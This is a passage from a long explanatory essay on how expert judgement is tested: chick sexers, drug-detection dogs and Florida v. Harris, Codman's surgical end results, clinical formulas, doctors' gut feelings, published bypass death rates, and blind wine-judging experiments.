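About half of all chicks are male, so someone who gave the same answer every time would be right only about half the time. Because sexers work quickly, a large sample is easy to collect. If an expert sorts 1,000 chicks and gets 980 right, the true accuracy is probably between 97% and 99%. A guild that examined one masterpiece could not measure a craftsman's skill this precisely.

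To check the sorting by raising chicks, a hatchery has to keep both groups. A farmer who buys females will eventually notice a cockerel among them, but if the hatchery kills the chicks sorted as male, nobody will find out whether any were female.

Philosophers are interested in chick sexers because they seem to know something without being able to justify it. In a popular version of the story, trainees guess and a teacher tells them whether they are right, until one day they can do it. People can learn patterns this way without noticing, but Horsey cites experiments suggesting that they do so only if they are paying attention to the relevant feature. He says that chick-sexing teachers pointed out the features that mattered and discussed rare or confusing examples. In an early article that Canadian Poultry Magazine reprinted, the writer mentions letters asking whether only a few Japanese people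 with "an extra sense" could learn the skill.

In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested how much of the skill somebody could put into words. They showed untrained people 18 pictures of chicks' vents, including some rare and difficult ones, and these novices did slightly better than chance. Horsey thinks they took a prominent bead as a sign that the chick was male, which is right only slightly more often than not. Biederman and Shiffrar then told them which structure to look at and what difference in shape to look for. This advice came from an interview with a very experienced sexer. When the novices judged the same pictures again in a different order, they did about as well as experts.

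The experiment shows that the most useful part of the skill was easy to explain, even though experts working at full speed often could not say what they had based their decisions on. It does not show that a page of instructions can replace the training. A hatchery worker has to pick up a live chick, open the vent without hurting it and decide within seconds, and 18 pictures are too few to show whether the novices would reach 98% accuracy.

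Even when an expert cannot explain a skill, someone else may therefore be able to. Similarly, in 1940 Britain needed many more people who could identify aircraft, but the enthusiasts who were good at it did not know how they had learned or how to teach others, so the training centres had to work out their methods partly by trial and error. Trainers now tell soldiers which features to look for.

Knowing which features an expert uses also helps to predict when the expert will fail. Experienced birdwatchers can often recognise a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz". Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz none of them recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. Nobody could have predicted this mistake from the birdwatchers' good record on ordinary birds, but someone who knew how much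 they relied on overall shape might have expected it.

### Aldo's two alerts

On 24 June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was visibly nervous and refused a search. Wheetley led his dog Aldo round the truck, and Aldo gave his trained signal for drugs, called an alert, at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine, including 200 pseudoephedrine pills and 8,000 matches. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

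The courts had to decide whether Aldo's first alert had given Wheetley probable cause, the reasonable grounds that police need for such a search. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that it had not. It held that training and certification alone could not establish a dog's reliability, and restated this in *Harris v. State* (2013). The court wanted field records showing how often a dog had alerted and officers had found nothing. It thought these might reveal a handler who was prompting the dog, perhaps unconsciously, or a dog that could not tell drugs from their leftover smell. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. According to JURIST's *Florida Supreme Court Erred in Drug Dog Ruling* (2012), the court also complained that the case record lacked details of what a dog and handler had to do to pass the certification test.

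The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan objected to making any single kind of record compulsory and argued that field records are less informative than they seem. If a dog walks past a car full of drugs without alerting, the officer usually doesn't search it, so nobody discovers the miss. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs may be well hidden or have left a smell behind. Harris regularly used methamphetamine and could have left traces on the door handle. In a controlled test, by contrast, the organisers know where the drugs are. The Court held that a certificate from a genuine organisation, or recent success in a training programme that tested the dog, can be enough to trust the dog's alert if the defendant does not successfully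 challenge that evidence.

Field records can also make a dog look better than it is. Suppose 40% of the drivers an officer finds suspicious carry drugs, and the dog alerts whenever it senses the officer's suspicion. About 40% of its alerts will then lead to drugs, even if it has no sense of smell. To find out what the dog adds, someone would have to search equally suspicious cars where it did not alert and compare the results.

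The Supreme Court was right that a good test needs known answers, but the person holding the lead must not know them. Wheetley hid the drugs himself in Aldo's weekly training, and Aldo always found them, according to the training logs. Wheetley was in the same position as a questioner who already knew the answer to the sum he gave Hans. Harris's lawyers raised the lack of blind testing in the Supreme Court, but the justices refused to consider it because nobody had raised it at trial.

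Aldo's certificate was also weak evidence because it had expired the year before the first stop and he had earned it before he began working with Wheetley. *You Are Not My Handler!* (2018) compared nine dogs working with two handlers. The dogs detected significantly less with the second handler, and three would not work for that person at all. But the Court also relied on a 40-hour course that Aldo and Wheetley had completed together in 2005.

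### Searching where there is nothing to find

Two years before the ruling, researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested whether handlers' beliefs could affect the result of a search (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011, *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*). They recruited 18 teams of dogs and handlers who searched for drugs, explosives or both. Each team made eight short searches, 144 in all. None of the search areas contained a target scent, so every alert was wrong. In half the searches, the researchers put up a piece of paper and falsely told the handler that it marked the location of a scent. They also hid sausage and tennis balls in half the searches to attract the dog. Some searches had both the paper and the decoys, and some had neither.

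The handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches produced none. Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs* quotes the paper's finding that the four set-ups did not differ in the total number of alerts, but did differ in where the alerts occurred. Handlers reported more alerts at the paper markers, which were meaningful only to them, than at the hidden food and toys, which interested the dogs.

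The experiment does not show how the handlers' beliefs had this effect. A dog may have responded to a movement or a pause, as Hans did, or the handler may have reported an alert when the dog had not given one. The Animal Legal & Historical Center discusses both possibilities and calls unconscious prompting the "clever Hans" effect. Either mistake can subject a driver to a search. The study cannot show how often dogs are wrong at the roadside, because the researchers deliberately misled the handlers and there was nothing for the dogs to find.

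A better certification test would include some cars with hidden drugs and some without. Neither the handler nor anyone else the dog could see would know which cars had drugs or how many did. The organisers could also mislead handlers about a few cars, as Lit and her colleagues did, to see whether the dog followed the smell or the handler. Aldo's perfect training record shows that he and Wheetley could find drugs Wheetley had hidden, but not whether Aldo was responding to the drugs or to Wheetley. At the roadside, Wheetley did not know whether a car contained drugs, so an alert from a dog that depended on him would add no evidence beyond his own guess.

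## Doctors' judgement against patients' outcomes, 1910 to 2026

A surgeon who sends a patient home may never learn whether the operation worked, whereas Wheetley could check Aldo's alert within minutes by searching the truck. In the early twentieth century few hospitals tried to find out how their patients fared. But patients eventually recover, relapse or die whatever their doctors believed, so medicine later produced some of the best evidence on whether experts' judgements are right. Comparing doctors with one another is harder because they treat different patients.

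### A card for every patient

Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, thought every hospital should follow every patient for long enough to see whether the treatment had worked, and ask why if it had not. He called this the end result idea. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) describes how Codman explained the idea to Edward Martin, who wanted to found an American college of surgeons, during a cab ride to London in the summer of 1910. The two men realised they could check surgeons' claims to special skill against the surgeons' results.

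In 1911 Codman opened his own hospital of ten or twelve beds and kept a card for each patient. He recorded the symptoms, the diagnosis on which he based the treatment, the main points of the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis, and the result each year afterwards (Codman, 1918, *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*). One specimen card describes a patient with a gangrenous appendix who was perfectly well a year after the operation. Another describes a patient with vague symptoms whose doctors disagreed, waited four weeks, then operated and found nothing wrong. That patient developed two complications and was no better a year later. Codman remarked that even a trustee, one of the laymen who governed a hospital, could see that the hospital had failed to help the second patient.

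He also gave each imperfect result one or more causes. The surgeon might have lacked skill, judgement or care, or made the wrong diagnosis. The patient might have had an incurable disease or refused treatment. The last type of cause was an accident that nobody knew how to prevent.

Codman's first patient was a man of 35 with attacks of painful indigestion. Codman expected to find an ulcer but found none, so he removed the appendix, which turned out to be normal. Three years later the man was well, apart from one brief attack of indigestion, but Codman still marked the case as an error of diagnosis. The patient's recovery would have hidden this mistake if the card had not included the diagnosis Codman made before he operated, which he could compare with what he found.

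Hospitals could use this method without anyone explaining why a treatment worked, and doctors have often used drugs before anybody knew how the drugs worked. But hospitals had to admit failures, and Codman thought nobody who ran a hospital had a reason to do that. Few surgeons had results so much better than their colleagues' that they would welcome a comparison. The analysis was tedious and unpaid. A superintendent who insisted on good results would lose his job, and trustees audited the hospital's money but not its treatments. Patients assumed somebody was already checking. According to *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, doctors were also reluctant to involve people from outside the profession.

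In 1914 Codman resigned from the Massachusetts General Hospital, then asked it to appoint him surgeon-in-chief because his patients had done better than other surgeons' patients over the previous ten years. The hospital promoted surgeons by seniority, so his request was as much a protest as an application. The next year, while chairing a medical meeting, he unveiled a cartoon that showed wealthy Bostonians as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs towards Harvard's doctors. He lost friends, income and his teaching post at Harvard. Donabedian considers some of his behaviour needlessly provocative, so the hostility may have been partly to Codman himself and not only to his idea.

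*A Study of the "End Result" System*, a 1918 review in The Hospital, called the notes on success and failure in Codman's own report "extraordinarily frank". But Codman admitted that readers had only his word for the results, and he had no comparable figures from other hospitals. Donabedian adds that Codman did not think to adjust statistically for how ill patients were. Codman said he had never refused a patient because the case was too serious, but also that he did not accept everyone. He could use his records to see where he had gone wrong, but not to show that he was better than other surgeons.

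When Codman returned from the army in 1919, his hospital had closed and he was in debt. Part of his approach survives in morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss deaths and complications. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* reports no definitive evidence that these conferences achieve their aims, partly because researchers cannot easily separate the meetings' effect from everything else that affects patients.

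### Clinicians and formulas

Codman judged doctors by what happened after treatment. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. Such a formula multiplies each of a few recorded facts about a person by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The clinicians were mostly clinical psychologists, and the predictions covered outcomes such as success at college, relapse or violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Kahneman and Klein, reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

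William Grove, Meehl and others later collected 136 such comparisons. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl conclude that formulas are almost always at least as accurate as clinicians. In the meta-analysis that Grove and colleagues published in 2000, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Roughly half the studies showed no substantial difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

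A formula has advantages even when it is no more accurate than clinicians, since it costs almost nothing to use and anyone can check how it produced its answer. Meehl thought clinicians did poorly partly because they ignored base rates when discussing individual patients. Another reason is that clinicians often reach different conclusions when they see the same information twice, while a formula always gives the same answer.

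### A formula made from an expert

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used this difference in consistency to improve on clinicians' judgements. He gave 29 clinicians a set of 11 personality test scores for each of 861 patients and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Other people had already diagnosed the patients independently. Goldberg worked out from each clinician's judgements how much weight that clinician seemed to give each score, and turned the weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

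A little algebra shows how an imitation can be better than the original. Put the clinician's ratings, the formula's predictions and the true answers on scales with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The clinician's rating, *J*, then has two parts, one that follows the formula's prediction, *M*, and a remainder, *E*, that is uncorrelated with it:

*J* = *rM* + √(1 − *r*²) *E*.

Here *r* is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula's predictions. If *M* has a correlation of *a* with the truth, and *E* has a correlation of *c*, the clinician's correlation with the truth is

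*ra* + *c*√(1 − *r*²).

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5. If the remainder is just inconsistency, caused perhaps by tiredness or by the previous case, then *c* is zero, and the clinician's correlation with the truth is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the formula. If the remainder includes insight that the formula has missed, the clinician can do better than the formula, but in this example only if *c* is more than about 0.17.

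Goldberg's results suggest that most of what the formulas left out was noise. Kahneman and Klein call this the only plausible explanation, and cite a later meta-analysis that found the same effect across many studies of judgement. But Goldberg's clinicians had little chance to show any other kind of insight, because they never met the patients and saw only their test scores.

The experts do not have to describe their methods for this to work, because a researcher can estimate the weights from their decisions, as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes and films. But the formula also reproduces the experts' mistakes. If a clinician gives weight to an irrelevant score, the formula will too, and more consistently.

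### What the clinicians could reply

One objection to formulas is that they cannot allow for a rare but decisive fact. Meehl himself gave the standard example. A formula based on a man's habits might predict that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction.

Clinicians may see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 700 right, and a clinician reverses 100 of them. If the formula was wrong about 40 of those, the clinician corrects 40 mistakes but makes 60 new ones, and the total falls to 680. This clinician has some skill at spotting the formula's errors, since they make up 40% of the reversed cases but only 30% of all cases. But overriding a yes-or-no formula helps only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician reverses. A hospital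 can check this by recording the formula's answer each time someone overrides it.

Clinicians can also argue that they notice things nobody has thought to put in a formula. The studies Meehl reviewed are a partial answer to this, because the clinicians had extra information and still did worse. But some nurses in newborn intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could not at first say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and gradually identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used the findings to train new nurses.

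Someone also has to choose a formula's variables, such as laboured breathing, and examine the patient for them. The studies compare two ways of combining information, so they do not show that a formula could replace the person who collects it. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for children that combines fixed criteria with the doctor's intuition. Doctors can largely rule out serious infection if they have no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child is not short of breath, has no temperature above 39.5°C, and does not have diarrhoea between the ages of one and two and a half. The rule includes the gut feeling even though the doctor may be unable to explain it. It caught 97% of serious infections and correctly cleared 87% of the other children.

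### Regular surroundings and practice

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of intuition. In the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the officer school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about each new candidate. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They recognised the situation, thought of one plan and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan or tried the next one that came to mind.

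Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition that needs two conditions to develop. First, the environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, even if the expert cannot say what they are. Second, the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. In contrast, public information is unlikely to reveal how a particular share will perform, because the price already reflects it, so a trader has few reliable cues to learn even over decades of practice.

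An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a mistaken intuition can feel the same as a sound one. A profession can also meet the two conditions, reliable cues and feedback on mistakes, in some tasks but not others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but poor at noticing fraud. Trainee chick sexers meet both conditions if someone tells them which chicks they got wrong. Art connoisseurs may have reliable cues, but they seldom find out about their mistakes.

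Feedback can also be misleading if an expert's prediction brings about the outcome. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a particular patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. His track record would have looked excellent.

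The conditions help identify where intuition is worth testing, but testing is still necessary because people cannot always tell in advance whether an environment is regular. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for about fifteen years before it was clear that their long-term predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

### Gut feelings about sick children

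Family doctors who see feverish children seem to meet the conditions fairly well, because serious infections have physical signs and the doctors see a great many children. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues tested doctors' intuition in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), using 3,890 children who had visited family doctors or community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium, with a recent illness. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and also any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the reason was unclear. The researchers counted "unsure" as a gut feeling. A panel that did not know the doctors' answers then decided which children had been admitted to hospital with a serious infection.

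| Children | Serious infections | Infections with a gut feeling | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,890 | 21 | 13 (62%) | 107 |
| The 3,369 whose assessment was reassuring | 6 | 2 (33%) | 44 |

The second row is the better test of whether intuition adds anything, because the ordinary assessment had missed all six of these infections. A gut feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 0.2% to 4.4%, a large increase, but about 22 of every 23 such feelings were false alarms. Taking a second look at 46 children to find two serious infections may well be worthwhile. However, the 33% detection rate is based on only six infections, and the researchers' margin of error ran from 4% to 100%.

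The doctors failed to refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, even though they had recorded a gut feeling about four of them. Gut feelings may also have looked more accurate than they were, because children who prompted one were more likely to be sent to hospital, where further tests might have led to an admission. However, the results were similar for children whom the doctors had first thought not seriously ill.

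The doctors' intuition came partly from the parents. When the assessment was reassuring, doctors were much more likely to have a gut feeling that something was wrong if the parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones. Convulsions, weight loss and a child who did not laugh also made the feeling more likely. But the features the researchers measured explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings.

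The second condition, practice, is harder to meet than it seems. Only about one child in 185 had a serious infection, and Van den Bruel says in the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored* that vaccination has left doctors with less experience of such infections. They may instead learn what an ordinary illness looks like and notice when a child's illness looks different. The more experienced doctors in Flanders had fewer unexplained gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to include the cues that prompt these feelings in their conscious assessment.

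A larger study in England was less favourable to intuition. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, studied 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses reported having a gut feeling in 20% of cases. Of these children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors, including wheezing and the skin pulling in around the ribs as the child breathed. Gut feelings were much more clearly linked to treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others.

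The two studies asked somewhat different questions. The English clinicians seem to have used "gut feeling" for any child who looked quite ill, including many with obvious signs. Their feelings predicted admission to hospital but added little to what a careful examination had found. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at the 3% of children who seemed only mildly ill but still gave the clinician a gut feeling, which is closer to the Flemish definition. They found no clear link with admission, and their estimate, though imprecise, suggests a much smaller effect than in Flanders. The English study also counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and viral wheezing, whereas the Flemish panel counted only specified serious infections.

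*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a 2019 study of children with fever, also found that a feeling of alarm had limited value, particularly among junior doctors. The study found reassurance more useful because it predicted that a child had no serious bacterial infection. A gut feeling therefore seems to be a good reason to examine a child again but a poor one to prescribe antibiotics.

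### Comparing surgeons fairly

In 1989 New York State began to collect the kind of results Codman had wanted. It did so for bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses another blood vessel to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. The state published death rates for each hospital from December 1990 and for individual surgeons from 1992. Because some surgeons operated on much sicker people, it used risk adjustment, which compares the actual number of deaths with the number expected among similar patients.

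Suppose that 1% of low-risk patients and 8% of high-risk patients in a state die after the operation, and that the overall death rate is 3%. Two surgeons each operate on 200 people. Surgeon A treats 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, so we would expect 1 + 8 = 9 deaths. Surgeon B treats only low-risk patients, so we would expect two. The risk-adjusted rate is the number of actual deaths divided by the number of expected deaths, multiplied by the state's overall rate.

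| Surgeon | Actual deaths | Unadjusted rate | Expected deaths | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4% | 9 | 2.7% |
| B | 4 | 2% | 2 | 6% |

Surgeon A's unadjusted death rate is twice Surgeon B's, but slightly fewer of A's patients die than expected, while B's patients die twice as often as similar patients elsewhere.

With so few deaths, luck can greatly affect a surgeon's recorded death rate. If 100 surgeons all had a true death rate of 3% and each operated on 100 patients, about eight of them would lose six or more patients by chance and so appear at least twice as dangerous as they are.

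Risk adjustment can also account only for what is in the records. Suppose half of the high-risk patients have a 4% risk of death and the other half a 12% risk, but the records do not distinguish them. A surgeon who can tell them apart at the bedside might accept 100 of the safer ones and turn away the rest. Based on the records, we would expect eight deaths, but only about four patients would die. The surgeon's risk-adjusted death rate would be 1.5%, half the state average, without any improvement in surgery.

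### Did publication save lives?

Deaths after bypass surgery did fall in New York. Hannan reported in 1994 on all 57,187 patients who had the operation on its own between 1989 and 1992. The actual death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, a drop of 21%. The risk-adjusted rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%, or 41%, because the records showed patients becoming sicker. Nearly half of the reported improvement therefore depends on those records. If hospitals had merely recorded illnesses more thoroughly, expected deaths would have risen even though patients were no sicker. Hannan's model predicted deaths accurately at ten levels of severity, which is reassuring but does not rule out that possibility.

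Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that the risk-adjusted death rate in Massachusetts fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994, although results were not published statewide there. Surgery was probably improving in many places for reasons unrelated to publication, so publication cannot account for all of New York's 41% drop.

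Other comparisons are more favourable to New York. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* describes a study of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The study found that deaths fell by 33% in New York and 19% in the rest of the country. Hannan later found, in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, that regions that published results or ran formal improvement programmes tended to have lower death rates than others. New Jersey was the only one of these regions to start its programme between 1994 and 1999, and the only one where the risk-adjusted death rate fell significantly in those years. The timing makes this better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, though it comes from only one state.

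Publication could plausibly have helped by prompting hospitals to improve their heart surgery programmes. Chassin, a former New York health commissioner, says the figures led many to do so, but he was not a neutral observer, because he had run the department that published them. Publication probably saved some lives among patients who had the operation, but nobody has shown how many.

### The patients who did not have surgery

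Death rates among bypass patients leave out the people whom surgeons turned away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the published reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates. In the same survey, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

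Dranove and colleagues point out that weaker surgeons have a particular reason to avoid difficult cases. If skill matters most when patients are very ill, a mediocre surgeon who treats only healthier people will have results almost as good as an excellent surgeon's. Even a good surgeon may turn down a risky patient, because a few unlucky deaths could ruin a reputation, while a few lucky survivals would improve it much less.

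Dranove and colleagues looked for this kind of gaming in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had both begun to publish surgeons' results, with changes in other states. They studied bypass patients and also everyone in Medicare who went into hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was in the heart attack group, so it should include people they refused.

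After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their previous use of hospitals, which the researchers took as a measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5%, with no such fall among heart attack patients. Some sick patients may have benefited, because more of them went to teaching hospitals, which are often better equipped for difficult cases. But patients who had already been in hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse overall. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because deaths among these sicker patients rose significantly in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

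Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data only partly support the claim that surgeons turned away sicker patients. In their main comparison, sicker heart attack patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, and the average health of bypass patients improved because surgeons operated on more healthy people. The researchers found a fall of about one percentage point in operations on sicker patients only when they compared New York and Pennsylvania with three nearby states. Sicker patients in the two states were also less likely to have angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, and both treatments were less likely to take place within a day. These changes might explain the worse results, but the study does not establish that they do.

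The Medicare study that found a 33% fall in New York's deaths also found no evidence that high-risk patients had lost access to surgery or had to leave the state for it. According to an earlier review, substantial numbers of New York patients were going to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. These disagreements are hard to settle because only two states had comparable reports, and any other change there at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of publication. Randomly assigning patients would have avoided much of this problem, and researchers later did so to test AI in breast screening in Sweden.

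A state can at least make it harder to improve a score by refusing patients. Pennsylvania later published results for heart attack patients as well as for bypass operations, so if a hospital avoided operating on a very sick heart attack patient and the patient died, the death still counted in its figures.

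## Wine tasters under blind test, 1976 to 2026

Wine tasters claim to know which wine is in a glass, how good it is and whether the bottle is genuine. An examiner who poured the wine can check the taster's identification against the label. Whether a bottle is genuine is also a matter of fact, though the forger may be the only person who knows. Quality is harder to check because nothing that later happens to a wine proves that it was good, whereas a patient's recovery or death can prove a doctor wrong. Since there is no measure of quality independent of people's opinions, researchers have mostly tested whether tasters agree with one another and with themselves.

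### Nine judges in Paris

On 24 May 1976 the wine merchant Steven Spurrier had nine leading French judges taste ten white and ten red wines from France and California without seeing the labels. They marked each wine out of 20. Californian wines won both groups, with Chateau Montelena's 1973 Chardonnay first among the whites and Stag's Leap Wine Cellars' 1973 Cabernet Sauvignon first among the reds. According to The Spectator's *How California disrupted the French wine industry*, neither winning winemaker knew that his wine was in the contest, so unlike a guild candidate preparing a masterpiece, neither could have prepared a special bottle.

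WGBH's *The Judgment of Paris* (2016) reports that one judge, the chef Raymond Oliver, tasted a Napa Valley Chardonnay and said, "Ah, back to France!" Spurrier had not asked the judges to name the country, so nobody counted how often they guessed wrong.

*Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time* (Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero, 2022) reprints every mark for the reds. Stag's Leap averaged 14.17 and Château Mouton-Rothschild 14.00, a total difference of 1.5 points across nine judges. If one judge, Christian Vannequé, had given Stag's Leap 15 instead of 16.5, the two wines would have tied. Five judges preferred Stag's Leap, two preferred Mouton and two gave them equal marks. The differences between each judge's marks for the two wines had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the average difference has a standard error of about 2.4/√9, or 0.8 points. The marks are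 therefore compatible with an advantage of nearly two points for either wine.

The method of counting also matters. In *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically*, Ashenfelter and Quandt argued that judges should rank wines so that each judge has equal influence. Stag's Leap still came first in their analysis of the same tasting. But Gergaud and colleagues cite another analysis that used only the nine French judges' rankings and put Château Haut-Brion first. Adding the two organisers' rankings returned Stag's Leap to first place.

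Although a Californian red came first, the four French reds averaged 13.1 and the six Californian reds 10.6. Lindley's *Analysis of a Wine Tasting* (2006) found national differences among the reds, and estimated that even skilled tasters can often be wrong by as much as three points. Wine Gourd's *The Judgment of Paris demonstrated nothing, statistically speaking* (2020) analysed the reds and whites together and found no significant difference between the countries. Its title goes too far, because the same analysis found that some wines scored consistently better than others. The tasting did not reliably show which wine was best, but it was good evidence against the belief that any expert could taste the superiority of French wine.

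Repeating the tasting has not settled how the wines rank. On the tasting's fiftieth anniversary, a group in San Francisco tasted the same wines blind and put the 1970 Heitz Martha's Vineyard first, according to *Judgment of Paris Revisited* (2026). The French judges had placed it ninth of the ten reds in 1976. The difference may be due as much to fifty years of aging in the bottle as to the change of judges.

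Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, notes that the organisers never disclosed the order in which they poured the wines, so nobody can check whether a wine benefited from its position. A competition at the University of California, Davis, in May 2026 randomised the pouring order to address this problem. Sixteen judges tasted 25 finalists, and UC Davis' *Vine to Mind 2026* (2026) reports that the competition's organisers used rankings and confidence intervals to identify differences larger than chance would explain.

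### The same bottle three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owned a small Californian winery. Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards* says he wondered why wines like his could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. To find out, he tested judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008.

In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) reports on a test in which each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including hidden sets of three samples poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

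Leonard Mlodinow reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2009 that a judge's scores for the same wine typically varied by about four points either way on a scale from 80 to 100. He added that the most consistent judges in one year were only average in other years, which suggests that they had been lucky. Even a judge who chose at random between no award, bronze, silver and gold would give three glasses of the same wine the same result one time in 16.

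Hodgson could do this experiment without knowing how good any of the wines were. He only had to know that the three glasses held the same wine. But a judge can be consistent and wrong. Suppose a judge's score is

*S* = *Q* + *B* + *E*,

where *Q* is the wine's quality, *B* is a steady error, such as extra points for sweetness, and *E* is an error that changes from glass to glass. When the judge tastes the same wine again, *Q* and *B* stay the same, so the experiment detects only *E*. Someone who ranked wines by the depth of their colour could pass perfectly without tasting anything.

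Poor consistency limits accuracy. If a judge scores the same wines twice and the two sets of scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the correlation between the scores and quality can be no higher than √*ρ*. With a *ρ* of 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. A higher *ρ* raises the limit, but the judge's accuracy could still be anywhere below it.

Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, suggested that an expert should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa, a statistic that measures a judge's consistency. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A judge who does no better than chance scores 0, and a perfectly consistent one scores 1. The 0.7 threshold is a convention, and fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies met it. Spangher and colleagues quote a 2013 paper by Hodgson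 and Cao, which found that many judges who failed an accreditation test had "vast professional experience in the wine industry".

### Do panels solve the problem?

A State Fair judge replied in *Wine competitions* that judges are fallible, which is why competitions use panels. Averaging several judges should indeed help. Bodington found that the correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, the average scores of two separate panels of four should have a correlation of

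4*r* / (1 + 3*r*).

This is 0.8 when *r* is 0.5, so the panels would be much more consistent than their members. But averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. Bodington notes that the State Fair's forms gave the grape variety, vintage, alcohol content and sugar content, so the judges were not entirely blind. He also cites an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines were Californian, and Californian wines lower when they believed the wines were from New Jersey.

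In practice, medals have been much less consistent than this calculation suggests. Hodgson (2009) compared the results of 13 US competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of these gold medallists won nothing at another competition. Winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another.

Chance alone can produce many medals. If every competition gave gold to a random 10% of entries, a wine that entered six would have a 47% chance of winning at least one. The winery could then advertise the gold and leave out the wine's other results. Some disagreement between panels may reflect different tastes rather than mistakes, since one panel might like heavily oaked wine and another might not. A shopper still learns little from the medal, because the label does not show what kind of wine the panel liked.

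### Predicting Bordeaux from the weather

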